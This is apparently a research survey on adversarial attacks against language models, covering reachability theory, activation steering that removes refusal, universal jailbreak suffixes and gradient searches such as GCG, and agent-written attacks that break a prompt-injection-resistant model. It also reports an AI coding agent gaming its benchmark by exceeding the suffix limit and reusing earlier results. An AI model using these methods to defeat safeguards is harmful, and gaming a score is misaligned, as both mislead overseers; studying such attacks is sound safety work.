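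For example, two classes of text, positive and negative, might contain five million words each, with 10,000 neutral words that each make up one word in 100,000. Each neutral word then appears about 50 times per class, and $\sigma$ is 0.2. By chance, about 213 of them will look at least 1.5 times as common in positive texts as in negative ones, and the most skewed will probably look about twice as common. A naive Bayes classifier adds up these log-ratios over a text, so each copy of the most skewed word would add about 0.69 in favour of "positive". If a review contains ten truly negative words worth 0.7 each, appending 11 copies outweighs them. With ten times as much training text, almost none of the 10,000 words would reach the 1.5 ratio, but words ten times rarer would take their place.

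Kuleshov and colleagues tested classifiers with a search that tries every allowed replacement of one symbol, keeps the most damaging results and repeats. On Yelp reviews, the new text's average word vector had to stay close to the original's, and a language model had to assign both texts similar probabilities. Replacing about 10% of the words cut the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, from 94.7% to 33.2%. Random replacements left accuracy at 94.5%.

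A second task was to distinguish mouse gene segments from copies with half of the DNA letters randomly changed. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter units called codons, and different codons often encode the same amino acid. The attack only swapped codons for such synonyms, so the protein stayed the same. This makes the task a cleaner test than text, where few words are perfect synonyms. Changing 9% to 10% of the letters cut an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%.

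These experiments show that the attacks work, but not that chance correlations are the reason. The DNA result fits that explanation badly. Only 64 codons exist, and each probably appears tens of thousands of times in the 100,000 training sequences, so there is little sampling error. But randomly changing half of the letters alters how often each codon occurs, so codon frequencies truly differ between the two classes. A classifier that relies on them is using what Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature. Kuleshov and colleagues allow for such real correlations as well as chance ones. Patterns of several codons are so numerous that chance can still matter. Varying the amount of training data would test this by showing whether the attacks weaken as the data increases.

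They also found that training the DNA classifier against small changes to its embeddings raised its accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9%. This training doesn't change the token frequencies in the data, so part of the weakness presumably came from how the network processes embeddings, as in image models.

In a large language model, chance correlations of single tokens should be negligible for anything it learned from trillions of words. Combinations of tokens are more susceptible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion ordered pairs, and many of those will be rare in any dataset. *FlipJev* (2026) offers some evidence that suffixes can work through surface patterns like these. It examines suffixes that flip the answers of Jev, a model that makes decisions about documents. If the suffixes worked as commands, an added instruction about the boundary of the document should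 have weakened them. Instead, they flipped the answers for 155 of 264 documents with that instruction and 122 without it. The strongest starting text for one group of searches was a question that mentioned the label but requested nothing. These results favour word patterns over commands as the explanation, but they don't show whether the patterns arose by chance.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

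Classifiers choose among a few labels, while a language model can produce an enormous number of outputs, and a short prompt may not be able to elicit all of them. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed the concept of reachability from control theory to study this. Fix a model, a text $x_0$ that the attacker can't change, and a limit of $k$ tokens. An output $y$ is reachable if some prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens makes the model produce $y$ after reading $u$ and $x_0$. The model always picks its most likely next token, so each prompt has only one output. The reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains all such outputs. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset of pairs $(x_0, y)$ if

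$$\Pr\{y \notin R^k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon.$$

Bhargava and colleagues measured this for single-token outputs on three models with up to 40 billion parameters. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens to place before a short Wikipedia passage. The article's actual next token was reachable in over 97% of 5,000 cases. The model's 75 highest-ranked tokens were reachable at least 85% of the time. For targets spread evenly over the whole ranking, the search on Falcon-7b succeeded only 46% of the time. These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove no prompt exists.

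Among the tokens that the search reached, a token's original rank hardly predicted the length of the prompt needed to make it the most likely. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. A token's low probability on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that no prompt will elicit it.

Because tokens are discrete, short prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of longer outputs, a limit that image classifiers do not face. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000 times as many strings of 11 tokens as of ten. Prompts of up to ten tokens can therefore reach at most about one in 32,000 of the 11-token outputs, and one in $10^{45}$ of the 20-token outputs. But nearly all of the excluded strings are gibberish, and an attacker will usually accept any of many fluent texts with the same content. The counting argument does not show that those texts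 are unreachable.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a model that moves information between positions. When the layer receives only the fixed text, part of its output is perpendicular to the target. If that part is longer than $k\gamma$ at any position, no prompt of $k$ tokens can cancel it, so the limit loosens in proportion to the length of the prompt. The factor $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of an embedding. The proof doesn't use the vocabulary and holds for any vectors up to the maximum length, so the limit comes from the size of the prompt and applies to soft prompts too.

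An attacker who can choose the embeddings at every position, with no bound on their length, escapes such limits. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are almost always surjective as functions of their embeddings. That means every possible final vector has some input that produces it. The core of the proof is short. A typical layer computes

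$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where LN rescales its input to a standard length and $f$ is continuous. Because of the rescaling, the second term never exceeds some length $M$. To produce a target $y$, one needs an $x$ that satisfies $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side maps a ball of radius $M + \|y\| + 1$ continuously into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any such map leaves at least one point where it was. That point is the required input.

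As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found embeddings that make GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which can't have been in its training data. They also point out that the theorem doesn't carry over to prompts made of tokens, so there is no general guarantee that every output has a text prompt that produces it.

### Steered states that match no prompt

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to its activations. Removing the component associated with refusal, for example, makes a chat model answer requests it would otherwise decline. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt can put the model in the same internal state as steering does.

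Their proof builds on a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A language model is injective if different prompts always lead to different activations at the last token. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for that activation, given a prompt $s$ and weights $\theta$, and compare two prompts through

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

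In standard models $h$ is real-analytic, which means that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weight settings with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting that separates the two prompts, so $h$ is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the prompts collide. They also prove that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into a collision.

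Computers round their numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover a model running on real hardware. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the activations of 100,000 prompts in pairs, making about five billion comparisons, and found no collision in any model they tested. The smallest distance between two prompts' activations in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

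Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to steering. The steered activation at position $i$ is

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, \tilde s_i; \theta) + \lambda v,$$

where $F$ is the model's ordinary computation from earlier activations and the current token, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength. They replace $h$ with the squared distance between this state and the unsteered state of some other prompt. For a random $v$, the probability of an exact match is zero. The same holds for the vectors that people use in practice, which are differences between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could choose $v$ to force a match at one position, but the two states would then almost surely differ at the next. Intuitively, the possible prompts produce a scattering of isolated points in a continuous space, and a shift in a generic direction misses all of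 them.

Mishra and colleagues tested this on three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and gemma-3-1b, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. They used an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time, trying every token at each position and keeping the one that matches. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations every time. On steered activations it failed at the first position because no token gave a close match. When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour.

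The algorithm assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original. To relax this assumption, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied, but its activations moved further from the steered activations. Prefix tuning, which optimizes vectors instead of words, didn't reproduce the steered activations either, so discrete tokens alone can't explain the mismatch.

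### Similar behaviour from a different state

Requiring a prompt to match a steered state exactly is a very demanding standard. Even a random steering vector a billionth as long as a typical activation satisfies the theorem's conditions, so no prompt reproduces the resulting state exactly. But the model would almost always write the same text as before. The theorem's logic also applies to images. An image file has a finite number of possible contents, so adding a random vector to an image model's activations will almost surely produce a state that no image file produces.

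The useful question is how close a prompt can come to a target output. As a step toward answering this, *GenCtrl* (2026) proposes a coarse-grained version of reachability in place of exact matches, because string prompts can reach only a countable set of outputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that an input generated to approximate a model's outputs needn't resemble the original input. An injective model can therefore respond in nearly the same way to very different texts.

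Counting gives a rough idea of how many prompts it would take to come close to every activation state. Suppose an activation has 2,048 numbers and the states of interest fill a ball of radius $R$. Having a prompt within $R/10$ of every state requires at least $10^{2{,}048}$ prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are that many prompts of about 400 tokens. There are so few prompts of 20 tokens that most states in the ball would be at least $0.89R$ from the nearest one, so short prompts would not match most states even approximately.

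But an attacker doesn't need to match all 2,048 numbers if behaviour depends on only a few directions. Refusal seems to be such a case, since a single steering vector switches it off. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly activations on harmful requests line up with a model's refusal direction. The three most successful suffixes reduced this alignment a lot, while the three least successful barely reduced it. The successful suffixes consist of ordinary tokens, and they push activations the same way that steering does without having to reproduce the steered state.

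Mishra and colleagues' own figures illustrate the gap between states and behaviour. They compared steering with a simple text attack using 572 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if the response lacked typical refusal phrases.

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| gemma-3-1b | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
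| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with adversarial training on activations | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The measure is crude, as the high rates without any attack suggest, but in most of these models the text attack succeeded almost as often as steering. In the last row, steering still broke the model but the text attack never did. Mishra and colleagues correctly conclude that success with steering doesn't by itself imply a vulnerability to prompts. This matters for anyone evaluating a model that users can reach only through text. The theorem doesn't imply the stronger claim that steering reveals behaviours no prompt can elicit, and one failed text attack doesn't establish that claim for the last model.

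### What universal suffixes do to activations

Some adversarial strings work on many different requests, which suggests that they exploit something general. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, proposed a geometric explanation. In their view, a string that makes a model produce a certain kind of text acts as a single vector approximating that text's meaning. They averaged the last-layer vectors of sentences in a small GPT-2 model and projected them to fewer dimensions. The adversarial string landed near the offensive text it was optimized to produce and away from sentences on other subjects.

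However, this closeness may reflect little more than a shared topic. Strings optimized to produce claims against vaccination or for a flat Earth were also close to sentences that argued the opposite, and they didn't reliably produce the intended claims. Word order also mattered, since only six of the 24 possible orderings of one four-word string still led to coherent offensive output. This is hard to explain if the string works as a blend of word meanings.

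A later paper, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025), describes the mechanism more specifically by tracing how information moves through models under GCG suffixes. The attack depends on the flow from the suffix to the last few formatting tokens before the response begins. Suffixes that work on more requests dominate this flow more strongly. Suppressing the mechanism at least halved the attack's success with little loss of the model's usefulness, so the link is causal. This mechanism also fits the limit for attention layers, in which a prompt succeeds by outweighing the rest of the text.

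### Suffix length and robustness

If an adversarial prompt has to outweigh other text, longer suffixes should be stronger. In a test by Subhash and colleagues, five adversarial tokens reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten tokens reduced it to 0.4%. A defender who trains a model on attacks would then seem to need suffixes as long as the attacker's, and long suffixes take a lot of computation to find.

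Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that much shorter ones are enough. They analysed a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, while an attacker perturbs the last $M$ examples. After training against $M_{\text{train}}$ perturbed examples, the bound on the model's error under an attack with $M_{\text{test}}$ of them grows with

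$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}.$$

Training on suffixes twice as long can therefore offset an attacker who makes the suffix four times as long. This square-root relationship resembles the Hamming bound, but here each perturbation is a vector of bounded norm, used to represent the limited choice of tokens. The theory therefore accounts for the size of an attack but not its discreteness.

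As predicted, attack success in experiments on five language models rose with the ratio of the square root of the attacker's suffix length to the length of the suffixes used in training. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. If the training length stays fixed, this protection weakens as the attacker's suffix grows.

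### Absent inputs and hidden ones

Some targets are impossible to reach because text is discrete. Most exact internal states have no matching prompt, and most long strings can't be produced by any short prompt. But attackers usually have broader goals, such as getting a model to comply with a request in whatever words, and none of these theorems rules out inputs that achieve them. The theorems don't guarantee that such inputs exist either, because concentration requires independent tokens and surjectivity requires a free choice of embeddings. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has such inputs, and brute-force searches have found some.

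The prompt-recovery experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues illustrates how hard it can be to find a string even when it exists. They took the activations that GPT-2 produced on 20-token prompts, so a matching prompt existed, and injectivity made it unique. An earlier gradient-based method recovered none of the prompts, in runs averaging about 1.7 hours. Their own algorithm recovered all of them in 28 seconds on average, because it uses the activation at every position to find one token at a time. This takes at most a million trials, compared with about 50,000 to the power of 20 strings in the full search space. An attacker on a chatbot can't check each token this way, but the experiment still overstates the attacker's difficulty, because its task had exactly one solution and an attack may have very many.

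## Experiments on searching for adversarial text

A model can have adversarial inputs that no available algorithm finds, so the results of text attacks depend on the quality of the search as well as on the model. In mid-2023, two leading automated attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chat model. A month later, a new algorithm made Vicuna produce 88 of 100 target strings. That algorithm derives from a 2017 method that uses gradients to guess which symbol to replace.

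### Guessing swaps from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ then means subtracting one from the entry for $a$ and adding one to the entry for $b$. The gradient gives an estimate of how much this changes the loss:

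$$L(x_{a \to b}) - L(x) \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every character at every position. To change several characters, HotFlip keeps the few most promising edited texts and extends each by one flip per round. With ten texts and ten rounds, that takes about 100 forward and backward passes. Testing every possible flip exactly in the same search would take about 1.4 million forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

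HotFlip attacked a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. By changing up to 10% of an article's characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for over 90% of the articles. When a wrong answer with 50% confidence was enough, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

The method did much worse on a word-level classifier of film reviews. To preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped only words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they didn't change function words. They found just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. These restrictions probably explain most of the drop, but the two classifiers also represent text differently. A character-level model computes an embedding for any string of letters, including misspellings, so its embedding space is more densely filled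 than a word-level model's, which makes it more like an image classifier in that respect.

### When the estimate is wrong

HotFlip relies on the linear estimate to choose the flip. *GlitchMiner* (2024) criticizes HotFlip for evaluating only one candidate per step, and notes that such estimates are most accurate close to the current token. Choosing the flip this way can go wrong even with a vocabulary of three words.

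Suppose the words are "oak", "elm" and "ash", and each has an embedding of just one number: 0, 1 and 3. The attacker controls one position, which currently holds "oak", and wants the model to produce some target. At embedding $v$, the loss is

$$L(v) = 2 + (v-1)^2.$$

The attacker doesn't know this formula, but can compute that the loss at "oak" is 3 and the slope there is −2. The linear estimate of the loss for any other word is therefore $3 - 2v$.

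| Word | Embedding | Estimated loss | Actual loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak (current) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5.0% |
| elm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 13.5% |
| ash | 3 | −3 | 6 | 0.25% |

The estimated loss is lowest for "ash", where it falls below zero. A negative log-probability can't do that, so the estimate is wrong that far from "oak". An attacker who trusted it would make the target 20 times less likely. Running the model once on each candidate takes two forward passes and shows that "elm" is the better swap.

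Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, combined the two steps. They use the gradient to shortlist $k$ words, then run the model on each and keep the best:

$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k}\; E(w)^\top \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $E(w)$ is the embedding of word $w$, $y$ is the desired answer, and the gradient is with respect to the embedding at the position being revised. Shin and colleagues searched for a few "trigger" tokens that would make a language model perform a task when added to any input. They wanted to find out what the model had learned in training, not to attack it. On film reviews, the model RoBERTa reached 85.2% accuracy with a handwritten prompt and 91.4% with the best trigger. That trigger was a string of mostly unrelated words, so text that makes little sense to people can instruct a model better than a prompt written by a person.

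### Averaged gradients and blended words

Two later methods tried to improve on the estimate. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced ARCA, which searches for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together by maximizing

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x).$$

The function $\phi$ scores how well the pair shows the behaviour an auditor is looking for, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, favours outputs that the model would produce. ARCA revises one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output.

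ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens instead of taking the gradient only at the current token. In the three-word example, the slopes at "oak", "elm" and "ash" are −2, 0 and 4, and their average is about 0.67. A positive slope means the loss rises with $v$, so the ranking from best to worst becomes "oak", "elm", "ash". A shortlist of two now leaves out "ash", and the exact test chooses "elm".

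ARCA also supplies information that the gradient lacks when the attacker revises the output. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects later ones, but not how likely the model is to produce it, so the gradient is zero for the last token. ARCA gets this likelihood directly from the forward pass, which gives the probability of every possible next token at once.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid swaps altogether in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Their method, GBDA, gives every word a probability at each position and feeds the model the average of the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Gradient descent can adjust the probabilities in small steps, much as it adjusts pixels.

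The difficulty is getting back to text. In the example, a blend of two-thirds "oak" and one-third "ash" has embedding 1 and a loss of 2, as good as "elm". But an attacker who draws a word from this blend gets "oak" with a loss of 3 or "ash" with a loss of 6, for an average of 4. To discourage such blends, GBDA adds random noise before it computes the probabilities:

$$\tilde\pi_w = \frac{\exp\left((\theta_w + g_w)/T\right)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp\left((\theta_u + g_u)/T\right)}$$

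Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $\theta_w$, and $g_w$ is the noise. At a low temperature $T$, each draw puts nearly all its probability on one word, so the search has to find words that work on their own. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some samples fail even after the search has minimized its loss, so they draw several and test each one.

GBDA worked well on text classifiers. It cut a BERT model's accuracy on news topics to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for a leading earlier attack. But changing a classifier's output from one of four labels to another is a more modest goal than making a chat model write a particular phrase.

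### Tests with a guaranteed solution

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested ARCA and GBDA on that harder goal. Each attack could add 30 tokens after a user's question and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn separated the added tokens from the response, an obstacle that ARCA's designers hadn't considered. ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

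Either Vicuna's training had made it robust, or the attacks were too weak to expose its vulnerability. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. For some passages, the continuation was almost always the same. After "Barack", for instance, the model nearly always produces "Obama", but it may produce a closing bracket if the preceding text has opened one around the first name. Carlini and colleagues picked the rarest continuation they had recorded, which occurred about once in a million times, and tested whether the attacks could find any sequence that would produce it.

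ARCA passed 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. Passing the tests didn't require an astronomical number of guesses. If one sequence in a million works, random guessing has an even chance of finding one within about 693,000 tries.

The attacks were weak, so their failure on Vicuna is little evidence that Vicuna is robust. The tests ran only on GPT-2 because brute force on larger models required too much computation, but GPT-2 was also the easiest of the three models to attack. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break text-only chat models, partly because adversarial images already broke chat models that accept images.

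### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture with GCG, which searches for a suffix that minimizes the loss $L(x) = -\log p(t_1, \dots, t_H \mid x)$, where $t_1, \dots, t_H$ are the target tokens and the prompt $x$ consists of the request and the suffix. The target can be an exact string. If the goal is only to make the model comply, the target is a short opening that agrees to the request, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The opening also restates the request, because with a single agreeable word as the target, the search might find a suffix that changes the subject.

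Looking up an embedding in a table has no gradient, but as *ADAPT* (2026) explains, the lookup gives the same result as multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the table, and multiplication does have one. For position $i$ with embedding $v_i$, the entry of the gradient for word $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{i,w}} = E(w)^\top \nabla_{v_i} L.$$

In the three-word example, the entries for "oak", "elm" and "ash" are 0, −2 and −6. At each position, GCG shortlists the 256 words with the most negative entries, which gives 5,120 possible swaps for a 20-token suffix. It picks 512 of these at random, computes the exact loss for each, makes the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the process with a new gradient. The published algorithm makes that swap even if it raises the loss, which can help the search escape a local minimum.

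AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in that it first chooses one position and runs all of its tests there, while GCG spreads its tests over the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues ran both methods for 500 steps, with 512 tests per step, and compared them with GBDA and PEZ, which also optimize continuous vectors. The table shows success rates over 100 exact strings and 100 harmful requests, with a separate search for each.

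| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna | Exact strings, Llama-2 | Requests, Vicuna | Requests, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

GCG outperforms AutoPrompt by a very large margin at eliciting exact strings, but only by a small margin at eliciting answers to harmful requests. The benchmark's strings average 16 tokens, and the model must produce every token correctly. A harmful request has many acceptable answers and presumably many suffixes that lead to one, so AutoPrompt's weaker search did almost as well on Vicuna. An attacker with a broad goal therefore needs much less search power than the exact-string results suggest.

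Even GCG missed suffixes that existed. On Llama-2, searching for a separate suffix for each request succeeded for only 56% of requests. Yet when Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests at once, it worked on 84% of 100 other requests, and also on some other models. The two sets of requests aren't identical, but many of the separate searches probably failed because GCG didn't find a suffix that worked, not because the model was robust.

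### Why a poor estimate is good enough

Although GCG succeeds, *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls its gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap. The paper explains that the gradient describes continuous changes, while a swap is a discrete choice.

The exact tests compensate for this. A search that keeps only the best of 512 candidates can work even when most of the shortlisted swaps are useless. If only one in 100 shortlisted swaps lowers the loss, a sample of 512 includes at least one such swap 99.4% of the time.

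Testing the candidates takes a lot of computation. A full run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each takes 256,000 evaluations of the model, while the image attack by Carlini and colleagues took at most 500 gradient steps. The ratio of these counts somewhat overstates the difference, because a gradient step also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A GCG step is equivalent to 515 forward passes and an image step to 3, so GCG needs about 172 times as much computation for a model and input of the same size. Each GCG step still tests only about one in 1,250 of the possible single-token swaps.

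*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) speeds up attacks on embeddings by predicting the gradient from a forward pass. This raised the number of successes per second by 532% in a one-step attack, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded. In GCG, removing the backward pass would save about 0.4% of the computation, because most of it is spent evaluating candidates. Probe sampling reduces that larger part by using a small model to screen the candidates first.

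### Search algorithms written by AI agents

More than 30 other attack methods build on GCG or compete with it. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of 33 published attack methods with their results, and asked them to write better ones. An agent proposes an algorithm, implements it, runs it, reads the score and tries again, mostly without human help.

To measure the search alone, the main experiment used meaningless targets, each consisting of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The attack had to make the model produce them using a 15-token suffix and no other text. A method therefore couldn't benefit from a chat model's general tendency to comply. Every method had the same compute budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Counting only the 25 tokens of suffix and target, this allows about 286,000 evaluations of a model with seven billion parameters, slightly more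 than in the original GCG.

The agents' methods were compared with older methods, each tuned automatically over 100 trials. On the model Qwen-2.5-7B, the best tuned method reached an average loss of 1.41 per target token, while version 82 of an algorithm by the agent Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12. At these losses, the model would produce a ten-token target with a probability of about one in 1.3 million and 30%, respectively.

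That more-than-tenfold improvement is for the model and targets on which the tuner and the agent were competing. On new targets the gap on the same model was about eightfold, and over five models it was much smaller:

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 11.21 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 9.24 |
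| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 7.11 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| Best older method after tuning | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

The agent found a much better search for some models, but not for all. On Llama-2, version 82 did worse than untuned GCG, although the agent had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

These tests also almost certainly have a solution. Since the suffix is longer than the target, the attacker could in principle write an instruction to repeat the target. Another agent, GPT-5.5, noticed this and started its search from the target tokens, reaching a loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen. The researchers reasonably excluded this shortcut from the main comparison, but it shows that almost perfect suffixes existed. Plain GCG, which had exposed the weakness of earlier attacks on a similar test three years before, did badly here. It ended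 with a loss of 7.62, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05% per token. Guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.9, so ARCA, AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ did about as well as no attack.

The winning algorithm consists mostly of published methods. It builds on ADC, which blends words as GBDA does but narrows the blend as the search progresses. If $w$ is a running average of how many target tokens the model still gets wrong, ADC keeps about $2^w$ words at each position. That is 1,024 words when $w$ is ten, eight when it is three, and one when it is zero. The blend therefore becomes text gradually instead of in one large rounding step at the end. The agent combined ADC with a published trick that weakens the gradient at certain points inside the network, and tuned the settings. Kimi K2.6, an agent from a different company, independently arrived at the same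 combination.

The newer result suggests that GBDA and PEZ scored zero because they handled the return to discrete tokens badly. In 2023, those zeros could have been read as evidence that smooth optimization doesn't work on text. The agents didn't discover this from scratch, though. When Claude Opus 4.6 started from GCG alone, with internet access but without the library, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12.

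Some of the apparent progress in these experiments came from cheating. In a separate run, once the agent stopped finding real improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points, and began each search from the previous best result. The score on the training target improved a lot, but the attacks did no better on new targets.

The methods developed on random targets also worked in a more realistic setting. *Claudini* tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. Each attack placed an injected command and a 20-token suffix in the material the model was reading, to make it output one fixed word instead of doing what the user had asked. The best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. The agents had not developed their methods on this model or for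 this purpose.

The search worked directly with token IDs, and some of the sequences it found split into different tokens when they are written out as text and read by the model. This problem doesn't arise with images. An attacker who can only put text on a web page might therefore succeed less than 100% of the time. Many of the successful suffixes also contained readable fragments resembling what a person would write in an injection, so even a search with no preference for meaningful text sometimes produced something close to it.

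### Why people can beat gradients on text

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used four kinds of attacker: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes to earlier attempts, and people in an online competition. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero.

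On a subset of the tasks that both attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%. The human figure counts a task as broken if any of the competition's more than 500 participants broke it, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the algorithm. The comparison also doesn't directly test people against gradient attacks, but Nasr and colleagues considered those too unreliable on text to recommend, and advised researchers to use the other three methods. The comparison dates from October 2025, before *Claudini*, and nobody has compared the newer algorithms with people on the same tasks.

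Simple gradient methods find better adversarial changes to images than any person could. The best attack shifts pixels slightly across the whole image, in a pattern that can be computed directly from the gradient but that people can't see or work out themselves. Understanding the picture doesn't help, because a change that a person would think of, such as painting over a cat's ears, is far larger than the attack is allowed to make.

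In text, the gradient is a much weaker guide, and attacks on chat models usually have no limit on how much of the text can change. A person can rewrite a whole paragraph, changing dozens of tokens together while keeping it coherent. GCG would have to make the same change one token at a time, through intermediate strings that may be worse than both the start and the end. For example, turning "good morning" into "bon voyage" by single swaps requires passing through "bon morning" or "good voyage". If the loss is high at both, a greedy search will usually choose a different swap.

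People also know which kinds of writing redirect a reader, and much of the same writing works on a model trained on human text. People can learn from a refusal too, since it often includes a reason, whereas a gradient attack uses only the probability of one fixed target. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, but the explanations fit the methods they recommend, because a language model that proposes whole sentences has some of the same advantages as a person.

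### What a failed search can establish

A successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists, but the strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how often the same search finds inputs that are known to exist. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an adversarial input of a certain kind, and then ARCA fails to find one. If ARCA finds existing solutions 11.1% of the time, as in the tests by Carlini and colleagues, that probability falls to 47%. If it found them 99% of the time, the probability would fall to 1%.

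Few evaluations of defences report such a detection rate, and an attack success rate near zero is hard to interpret without one. Planted solutions make it possible to estimate the detection rate, but only for inputs that brute force can find. If just one string in $10^{20}$ triggers a behaviour, sampling a million strings almost certainly won't produce one to use as a test. A search that finds every planted solution as rare as one in a million may still miss that string.

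## Experiments that attack one model through continuous and discrete inputs

Comparing an image classifier with a chat model changes the model, the task and the type of input at once. Many newer models accept images or sound as well as text, so researchers can attack the same model through each type of input. In 2023, attacks through images worked much better than attacks through text. Later results are mixed. In 2026 tests on four speech models, a search over text outperformed gradient descent on the sound wave.

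### Images against chat models

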